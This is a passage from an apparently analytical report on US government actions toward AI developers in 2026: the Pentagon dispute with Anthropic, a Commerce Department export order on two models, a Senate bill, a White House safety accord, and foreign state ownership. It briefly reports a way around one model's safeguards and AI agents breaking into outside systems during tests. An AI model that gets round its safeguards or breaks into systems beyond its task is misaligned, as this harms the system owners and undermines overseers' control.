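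The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains part of the courts' disagreement. Their findings about speech are harder to reconcile, but each has some support. The timeline suggests that the refusal led to the exclusion, while the memo and the officials' posts suggest that publicity made the response harsher. The courts also judged different measures. The D.C. Circuit reviewed an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which resembles an ordinary buyer's decision. Lin also reviewed an order to agencies with no role in defense and a ban on private business, which are much harder to explain as attempts to get reliable software for the military.

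### What it cost Anthropic

The Pentagon contract was small for Anthropic. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter, which is about 0.15 percent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

The larger danger to Anthropic was that other customers would leave, which is why its finance chief put the possible loss in the billions of dollars. Anthropic told the California court that it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients if all the measures took effect. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its non-defense work with the Food and Drug Administration.

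Lin's injunction came four weeks after the first announcements, so the effect of a full blacklist remains unknown. The government argued from Anthropic's growing revenue that the designation had done no real harm, and Lin replied that the growth came after she had blocked the designation. Her reply doesn't apply to the narrower exclusion under the 2018 law, which the D.C. Circuit left in force. Anthropic's revenue grew enormously despite that exclusion, so a developer of its size can evidently survive without defense work.

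Even the narrower exclusion could still hurt Anthropic. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The exclusion doesn't require this, but some contractors will find it easier than proving that they keep Claude out of their defense work.

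### How rival developers responded

Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Anthropic had just lost a customer to OpenAI, so Amodei was not a neutral judge of the deal.

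OpenAI, Google and others agreed in spring 2026 to supply classified networks. Under Hegseth's January policy, those agreements should permit any lawful use, though a developer could still add technical safeguards or interpret the law for itself. By refusing, Anthropic could keep only its own model from being used in ways it objected to.

Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities. In California, 38 people from major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from speaking openly about AI's dangers. Trade associations for government contractors also backed Anthropic because they feared their members could face similar penalties without warning.

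### Need without dependence

Anthropic could refuse Hegseth's terms because the Defense Department accounted for at most 3 percent of its revenue. A company like Lockheed Martin, which gets most of its revenue from the department, could hardly have done so.

The government also needed Anthropic more than its public statements suggested. It wouldn't have considered forcing the company to supply a product it could easily do without. That threat may have been partly a bluff, since Hegseth never carried it out, but officials' later behavior is stronger evidence. They allowed six months to remove a product they had called an urgent danger, and they kept negotiating after the designation. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model Mythos, which is useful for finding security flaws. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which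 is part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos around the same time.

Parts of the dispute closely fit the defense-contractor precedent. The Pentagon insisted on its own rules of use, excluded the supplier that refused them and turned to other suppliers. But this power covered only the Pentagon's own purchases, which were too small a part of Anthropic's business to make it drop its two restrictions. Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic would have put much more pressure on the company by threatening its private customers, but his own lawyers couldn't defend it.

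## The June 2026 export order and the White House accord

In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly went further against Anthropic than Hegseth had. Anthropic received a letter from the department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and within a day the company had switched off its two most powerful models for all customers worldwide.

### A letter about two models

The models were Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, and Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards and was open to the public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a notice to a single company that it needs a license for specified exports. The department sends such letters fairly often to makers of chips or chip-making equipment, usually about particular buyers in China. It doesn't publish them. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic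 “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), no earlier letter had been as broad.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation, section 744.22(b), lets the department require a license when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

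Anthropic now needed a license before giving any foreign person access to either model. This included foreign persons in the United States, because export law can treat releasing controlled technology to them as an export to their home countries. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too.

Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no quick way to tell them from foreigners. If a bank in Chicago builds Fable 5 into its software, Anthropic can see that the bank is American but not whether the analyst typing a question is Canadian. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Such checks would be a big change for a product sold to hundreds of millions of people.

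MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon researchers had found. Mayer Brown cites public reports that the technique gave access to the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The government published no evidence at the time, so outsiders couldn't judge who was right.

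### Eighteen days

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5, without a license, to organizations listed in an annex to a second letter. Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could also use it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the recipients as big companies and agencies, all of them American. Fable 5 remained restricted even though it had the stronger safeguards. This makes some sense, because a short list of known users is easier to monitor than the public.

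Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He didn't say what that meant in practice. He also reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations at any time and to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed.

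He withdrew the restrictions on June 30, and Fable 5 was back in public use the next day. The damage abroad was harder to undo. According to Chatham House, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of talks, and the EU lost it a few days later.

OpenAI received no order, but at the government's request it first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called the limited release a short-term step.

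On June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, an executive order set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, was asked in Congress what would happen if the next developer didn't come forward. He replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread, according to S&P Global (2026). After June, a developer would be unwise to treat the scheme as optional.

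### No interagency review

Kessler told the same hearing that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal approval.

He wouldn't confirm or deny a *Wall Street Journal* report that the chief executive of Amazon, which is both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor, had complained to the White House before the letter. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, and he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, as the office that makes such assessments. One department had therefore assessed the danger, chosen the remedy and decided when Anthropic had done enough. This arrangement allows a quick response in an emergency, but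 it leaves nobody outside the department to catch mistakes.

Mayer Brown doubts several parts of the legal reasoning. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something else, and the letter didn't identify that other thing. An earlier rule had covered model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model, but a customer who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not a copy of its weights. The export control bureau advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests its supporters think it lacks that power now. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

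Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Lutnick withdrew it soon afterward, which probably left a court with little to decide, so the next company to get such a letter will face the same uncertainty. Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute that sets out a fair and transparent process.

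### Licensing a model like a fighter aircraft

The letter worked much like arms export licensing. For 18 days, Anthropic needed the government's permission to give a foreigner access to Fable 5, as Lockheed Martin does to sell a fighter jet abroad. The annex to the second letter named approved users individually.

But the government's power over Anthropic came from export law, not from being its customer. Losing the Pentagon's business hadn't made the company change its terms. Export law gave the Commerce Department far more power over it, and would have done so even if the government had never bought anything from it. The letter therefore fits the defense precedent in its method, but the government's power as a customer doesn't explain it. A less noticed national security directive of June 5 fits the precedent better, because it does use that power. As Chatham House describes it, the directive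 requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology.

The letter fits the other precedents poorly. Lutnick made Anthropic turn customers away, which is the opposite of a utility's duty to serve. Britain tightened its control of the East India Company in stages over many years, whereas in 2026 the federal government took ten days to go from a voluntary scheme for examining models to blocking two of them.

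### The Senate tries to write a law

By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had got into outside systems during tests, and Senate leaders were negotiating a bill. Under the draft, AI developers would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof that they were doing so, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also block unsafe models, and the bill would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

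A Chinese account of the Reuters story, 凤凰网's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), adds that the secretary could send government examiners to test the companies' products. It names the negotiators as Republican majority leader John Thune, Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It reports that President Trump thought existing law gave the government enough power over technology companies, which suggested he wouldn't sign the bill.

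The draft would have given power like Lutnick's a firmer legal basis. A court could have asked whether a developer's precautions were reasonable, which is a more useful question than whether a chatbot's answer is an export. Much would have depended on what "reasonable" meant, which Reuters couldn't establish.

On September 16 a coalition of campaign groups asked Senate leaders for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The groups also wanted states to stay free to pass stricter laws, which the draft would have prevented.

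The talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee work on the bill would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Other bills also failed to advance. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had pressed for a vote on theirs (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to move a separate safety bill, but a Republican objection blocked it (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

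### The accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies on September 29, the day news of the stalled talks came out. "Super intelligence" is his administration's new name for all AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

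The text is two pages long, including the signatures. As Mascellino summarizes it, the companies should have four layers of control:

1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
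3. An external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else.

Banks use a similar structure, which makes sense because the engineers who run a control are badly placed to notice that it has failed. Someone else checks their work, and both report to the board.

The accord has no penalties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented the accord as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

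The accord had no dates either until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, as Stan (2026) explains in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. His vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson of the FTC and Emil Michael, who had written the Pentagon's case against Anthropic nine months earlier. The White House announced these deadlines:

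| Layer | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Publish a plan by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it by December 31 |
| External auditor | Hire one by December 31 |
| Board committee | Aim to meet and review compliance by January 31 |

A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, since there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The White House also announced no rules on who counts as an auditor. A professional auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the accord needs such rules, partly because careless auditors can undercut careful ones. Thorough auditors would gain from such rules, but the argument is sound because a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has an obvious reason to prefer a cheap and friendly one.

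A company breaks no law by missing a deadline. But if a developer told customers that an outside auditor was checking its models when nobody was, the FTC or a state could sue it for deception. California is already suing OpenAI over what the company told the public about its safeguards.

### A promise before a statute

The accord resembles the Kingsbury Commitment, AT&T's 1913 settlement, because in both cases companies under pressure offered to accept some supervision before a law required it. The AI companies signed the accord while senators were discussing mandatory tests, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations.

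AT&T got more for its promises, which ended an antitrust suit. The accord grants no monopoly or guaranteed return, and it doesn't protect the companies from state laws or private lawsuits. The administration had also scorned their request for an antitrust exemption. The companies may have gained time. The accord probably didn't kill the Senate bill, because the talks had already stalled and Trump had already signaled his opposition.

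AT&T also gave up more, and outsiders could easily check whether it had sold its Western Union shares, whereas a developer's internal controls are much harder to assess from outside. The accord fits the first step of the AT&T precedent, but it contains nothing about prices, access or entry, where utility regulation would begin.

### Do these rules favor incumbents?

Critics of safety rules usually complain that large companies can afford them and small ones can't. Suppose the four layers cost a developer $30 million a year. That would be a minor expense for Anthropic but 30 percent of revenue for a start-up with $100 million in revenue. Under the accord, the signatories will also meet regularly and agree on standards. If Congress later makes those standards law, future competitors will have to follow rules written by six of the richest companies in the world.

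The first reply is that the accord binds only its signatories. A start-up that ignores it saves the whole $30 million, so for now only the incumbents bear the costs. This could change without a statute if hospitals, insurers or government buyers insisted on audited models. Even then, a company training a frontier model already spends so much on computing that $30 million wouldn't decide whether it could compete. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers, as California did with the heavier duties in Senate Bill 53.

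The complaint about who writes the standards is harder to answer. The campaign groups proposed that the government set them, which would also give smaller developers an official to complain to. If the companies keep writing the standards, they could at least publish drafts and let competitors comment.

The June letter doesn't fit the complaint nearly as well, because it hurt one of the largest incumbents and left its rivals' existing models on sale. It did favor large customers, since for four days the organizations on Lutnick's list could use Mythos 5 to find flaws in their systems while smaller American companies had to wait.

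### What the next Congress could do

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican help. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained at Kessler's hearing that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. He would normally be next in line to chair the committee, which could then demand the evidence behind the June letter.

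Passing a law will be harder. Trump can veto it, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses, so Democrats would need many Republican votes or a must-pass bill to attach it to. The most likely compromise is to make the accord's audits mandatory, since six companies have already promised them and would find it awkward to object. A power to block releases would be more contentious, though Anthropic has asked for a law creating one, and the administration has already used such a power without clear authority from Congress.

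## State ownership and the practice of other governments

In 2026 the US government threatened, restricted and praised AI developers, but it didn't take a stake in any of the leading ones. Regulating private monopolies, breaking companies up and relying on private arms makers are largely American ways of dealing with powerful companies. Other governments have often chosen to own the same industries.

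### Telephones, oil and weapons abroad

An English court ruled in 1880 that a telephone was a kind of telegraph, which brought it under the Post Office's monopoly. The Post Office licensed private telephone companies until the end of 1911 and took a tenth of their revenue. When the licenses ran out, it took over the National Telephone Company, which ran most of the country's telephones, for about £12.5 million. The state then ran nearly all British telephones for more than seventy years, whereas the US government's 1918 takeover of American telephones lasted only a year. In 1984, the year of AT&T's breakup, the British government sold just over half of British Telecom to the public.

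Standard Oil's successors lost property to governments abroad. In March 1938, after a dispute over wages, Mexico expropriated its foreign oil companies, including one owned by Standard Oil of New Jersey. The American owners eventually accepted about $24 million, far less than they had claimed. Saudi Arabia more gradually took over the oil producer Aramco, which belonged to four American companies, three of them descended from Standard Oil. The Saudi government bought a quarter of Aramco in 1973, raised its share to 60 percent in 1974 and owned all of it by 1980.

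European governments own stakes in their arms makers. Italy holds about 30 percent of Leonardo, and France about a quarter of Thales. In 2021 Germany's state bank bought 25.1 percent of Hensoldt, which makes radars, because German law lets a shareholder with more than 25 percent block major decisions. These governments also buy the companies' weapons and license their exports, as the US government does with Lockheed Martin, so ownership gives them an additional form of control.

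In all these cases the state already controlled something the company needed, such as an operating license or an oil field. The US government has less of this power over AI developers, which don't need its permission to operate and get little of their revenue from it.

### Soft nationalization

Some AI policy researchers expect soft nationalization, in which the government gains increasing control of a firm through regulation, contracts and orders without taking ownership. They think Washington would add controls as its security worries grew and take over a developer only as a last resort, because cheaper measures would usually get it what it wanted. One version of the thesis lists 13 groups of policy levers, from reporting rules to a complete buyout. The table condenses them.

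| Area | Mild measure | Strong measure | US practice by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Reports on large training runs | Government-approved executives | Voluntary government access to new models before release |
| Customers and uses | Identity checks | Government chooses the customers | For 18 days, a license requirement for foreign access to two models |
| Computing power | A register of chips | Government allocates capacity | Export controls on advanced chips |
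| Staff and security | Security clearances | Limits on travel and changing jobs | Clearances for classified work |
| Ownership | A minority stake | A buyout of all shareholders | Stakes in chipmakers, but none announced in a leading developer |

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* sets out such measures in sequence. The government first makes sure it can see what developers are doing, then requires its approval for some releases, then brings developers into classified work. Seizure becomes a serious option only if all this fails or there is a crisis. According to the essay, the result would probably resemble the defense industry, with companies privately owned and the government getting priority in an emergency.

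Events haven't followed that order. The June 2026 export order restricted two models while early access for the government was still voluntary. More accurate was the essay's other prediction, that control would advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation.

The thesis is hard to refute because almost any rule can count as a step toward nationalization. American nuclear plants have resident government inspectors, but few people would call the plants nationalized. The thesis would be easier to test if it named particular decisions, such as when to release a model, and predicted when officials would start making them.

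### Taking over a failed developer

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, proposes outright government ownership, but only if investors give up on the companies. Schneier and Sanders think the companies may never make lasting profits, because models are expensive, go out of date within months and face free competitors that are nearly as good. After nationalization, the government would split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory supervised by Congress. Local or regional public utilities would run the computers and charge regulated fees.

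The condition hasn't been met. Three months after the essay appeared, investors paid about $81 billion for shares in Anthropic. But the company still has enormous spending commitments, so it is worth asking what to do after a collapse.

Schneier and Sanders argue that the labs could be useless to shareholders and still valuable to the public. This is possible, since plenty of useful research never makes money. But their evidence that the labs could collapse also weakens the case for rescuing them. If free models lag by only a few months, letting the labs fail would set the public back only by those months, provided somebody kept making free models. Many of the best free models come from Chinese companies, so an American government might want to pay for a domestic source anyway.

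Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects both government takeovers of AI companies and government shareholdings in them in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that competition shows which ideas work, and that officials who co-owned AI companies would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. The history of Britain's telephones gives his argument some support, because the Treasury often held back investment in the network, and in the 1970s new customers could wait months for a line.

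Thierer's argument is weaker against small stakes. A government that owned 2 percent of a developer and had no vote on its board wouldn't have to choose a research direction. But it would have a conflict of interest. If the Commerce Department had owned part of OpenAI in June 2026, its letter restricting Anthropic would have helped its own investment.

### The government as shareholder

This conflict already exists in other industries. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026) gives the total at the beginning of December. 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, puts the investment at about $30 billion. Counts vary because some deals give the government only a right to buy shares later. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026) includes companies in which the government has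 only such a right.

The terms differ a lot:

- **Intel.** In August 2025 the government got 9.9 percent of the chipmaker for about $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants into a purchase of shares. It has no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5 percent if Intel gives up majority control of its factories.
- **MP Materials.** In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in this rare-earth mining company, for a stake that could reach about 15 percent. It also guaranteed a minimum price for ten years and promised to buy the magnets from a new factory.
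- **US Steel.** The government holds a "golden share", which lets it veto certain business decisions but gives it no claim on profits.
- **Smaller chip companies.** In July 2026 the Commerce Department announced $874 million for seven firms in return for minority stakes, according to Nazzaro (2026), in *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*.

The MP Materials deal is the closest to defense contracting, because the government uses guaranteed orders to protect a supplier it needs. The golden share gives the government the most control for the least money.

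Intel's board thought it had little choice. According to board papers quoted in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026), a Commerce Department lawyer warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Refusal would have consequences, according to the papers, and a friend in the administration would bring benefits, including help with customers. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it had other customers and investors, whereas Intel was waiting for federal grants and badly needed orders for its factories.

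The government's stake in Intel has made money so far. It was worth as much as $61 billion before falling share prices cut its value to about $41 billion in October. This gain makes further deals more attractive to the administration, and President Trump has talked about a stake in Nvidia. Nvidia is much richer than Intel was, but it needs the government's permission to sell its best chips abroad.

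### Proposals for AI developers

Trump became interested in stakes in AI developers in June 2026. A 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). In early July, Sam Altman was reportedly suggesting that the leading developers each give 5 percent of their shares to an American public fund (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, 2026). OpenAI's contribution would be worth $62.5 billion at its later valuation of $1.25 trillion.

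Altman's idea resembles the East India Company's agreement in 1767 to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year, when the company wanted to keep the revenues of Bengal. The resemblance would be much closer if the developers got legal protection in return. If they all contributed equally, the government would have less reason to favor one over another, but it would still have a reason to favor all of them over a new competitor.

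Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, described in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. An investor who owned 10 percent of a company would own 5 percent afterward. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a list supplied by Congress. The commission would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it thought harmful. Companies such as Google would have to separate their AI business from the rest, so the bill combines public ownership with a breakup.

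The fund would pay out 5 percent a year, which on $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. Sanders says the companies would bear any losses. This is true in that the public would have paid nothing for its shares, but a fall in their value would shrink the fund and its payments. According to Mollenkamp's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, the tax would reach any AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales, far less than a frontier developer sells.

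### Legal and practical obstacles

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The law professor Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that Sanders's bill breaks this rule even if the seizure is called a tax. Otherwise, he writes, the government could take half of someone's house by calling that a tax. He considers Trump's method less clearly unconstitutional because a company that gives up shares under pressure has formally agreed to do so.

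Paying full compensation would be lawful but very expensive. Buying all of Anthropic at its first-day price would cost at least $1.3 trillion, more than six times the federal research budget that Schneier and Sanders cite. A bankrupt developer would be much cheaper, which is one advantage of their plan. The government took about 60 percent of General Motors during its bankruptcy in 2009, sold its last shares four years later, and lost roughly $11 billion on the whole rescue.

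Officials also need a law that lets them act. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress hadn't authorized the seizure. Congress has expressly allowed one agency, the International Development Finance Corporation, to buy minority stakes, and the Cato Institute leaves that agency's investments out of its count. The authority for other deals is less certain. Senator Todd Young, who helped write the law behind Intel's grants, says Congress never meant it to produce a large government stake. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public shares in AI companies.

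The Defense Production Act wouldn't fill the gap, because its priority orders cover a company's products, not the company itself. Milder measures can also lead to claims for compensation. According to Lawfare, xAI argued that a California law on disclosing training data took its trade secrets without payment. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law, and xAI appealed.

Money and a good law still wouldn't make the staff stay. The former lab engineer jhallard points out that Meta offered researchers pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and by early 2026 still hadn't rejoined the leading labs. Many of the best researchers are already rich and care more about the work and their colleagues than about pay. Schneier and Sanders would pay them like civil servants, whose ordinary pay scale ends at about $200,000. Such salaries might work after a general collapse, when nobody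 else was hiring, but if only OpenAI failed, Google could hire the people it wanted within weeks.

The computers would be another problem, because some of them belong to cloud companies and some are abroad. An American seizure order would not reach OpenAI's data center project in the United Arab Emirates. Buying the parent company's shares would solve part of the problem, since the company would keep its contracts, but the Emirates could still object to having the American government as a tenant.

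### Europe regulates without a frontier developer of its own

None of the five leading developers identified by Epoch AI is based in the European Union. The EU's best-known AI company, Mistral in Paris, has far less computing power than they do. The EU regulates the American companies when they sell to Europeans.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Developers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as documenting how the model works and summarizing its training data.

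These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and restrict their sale. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion, the maximum fine would be about $390 million, far less than the company would lose without its European customers.

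The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. After the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said on September 11 that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that by October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over break-ins by their agents.

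Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, partly because it mainly regulates models on the European market, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. The Commission also has few people to enforce the Act. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese news outlet Yicai reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

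The EU's Digital Markets Act, which is separate from the AI Act, could bring Europe closer to utility regulation. It requires the largest technology platforms to give competitors access on fair terms. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google should let competing AI services use the Android features available to Gemini, and how it should share search data with rivals. Google has these duties because it controls Android and its search engine, so they don't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. But they are the closest any of these governments has come to a nondiscrimination rule for AI.

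### China steers its developers

China's government has more power over its developers than the US government has over American ones, but it hasn't taken them over. The Cairo Review calls its method "state steering". Officials can influence a company through data rules, government orders, access to computing power and partnerships with state-owned firms. Since 2023, developers have also had to submit many public chatbots for a security assessment before release. A formal takeover might drive away the engineers and entrepreneurs the government wants to keep.

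State investors own small parts of China's AI industry. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1 percent of a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which now makes the Doubao chatbot, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, raised more than 1 billion yuan, or about $140 million, in March 2025 from investors that included funds owned by the city of Hangzhou. The ByteDance stake gave the state influence over the company, much like the American golden share in US Steel, while Hangzhou seems to have invested mainly to attract a promising company.

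Chinese officials also give companies direct instructions. In 2025 they told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, which helped Chinese chipmakers but made it harder for the technology companies to train AI models. According to the Cairo Review, there is no evidence that China's AI labs are deeply involved in its military industry, but an American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping the military.

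On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use one through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

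The Chinese draft would control the movement of the technology but not its use by online customers. In this respect it is narrower than Howard Lutnick's letter of June 2026, which stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 even when the model stayed on American servers. But the draft would cover a whole industry, whereas the American letter named two models from one company.

### Governments with only a market to offer

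The four precedents mostly show how governments treated companies based in their own countries. A government with no frontier developer at home can't revoke a foreign developer's charter or break up its parent company, and it usually buys too little to control the developer as a customer. Mexico and Saudi Arabia had no large oil companies of their own either, but the oil was under their land. Few countries that import AI control anything as hard to replace, though those with cheap electricity have some bargaining power over data centers.

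The EU's position with OpenAI resembles that of the American states that fought Standard Oil. Those states could punish a local affiliate but not its parent company. The EU can fine OpenAI or keep its models off the European market, but it can't decide who owns the company.

This power depends on the size of the market. Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year in profit from the EU and $20 million from Chile, and a new testing rule would cost it $100 million a year in each market. If both adopt the rule separately, the developer complies in the EU and leaves Chile. If Chile instead accepts the test results already prepared for the EU, the extra cost might be $1 million, and the developer stays. Small countries therefore have good reason to copy the EU's rules or negotiate as a group.

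The June export order ended the EU's access to Mythos, showing that even a large market can't guarantee supply. Like an ally that wants to buy F-35 fighters, the EU had to satisfy both the maker and the US government. In *Between retreat and return*, the political scientist Lucía Bosoer connects this dependence to demands for digital sovereignty, and observes that the United States is one of the few countries not making such demands.

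Some governments have started to build their own models. Schneier and Sanders name Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as countries with public AI labs. Those labs are well behind the frontier, but a government can run a stronger open-weight model from China or the United States on its own computers. If the best open-weight models stay about three months behind the frontier, losing access to Claude or ChatGPT would be inconvenient for most public services and more serious for cybersecurity. A downloaded model keeps working if Beijing or Washington later tightens its rules, but the government might not get the next version.

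## Why commentators choose the precedents they do

Writers have compared the same few AI companies to a colonial trading company, an electric utility and a national laboratory. They mostly read the same news, so the differences must come partly from the writers themselves.

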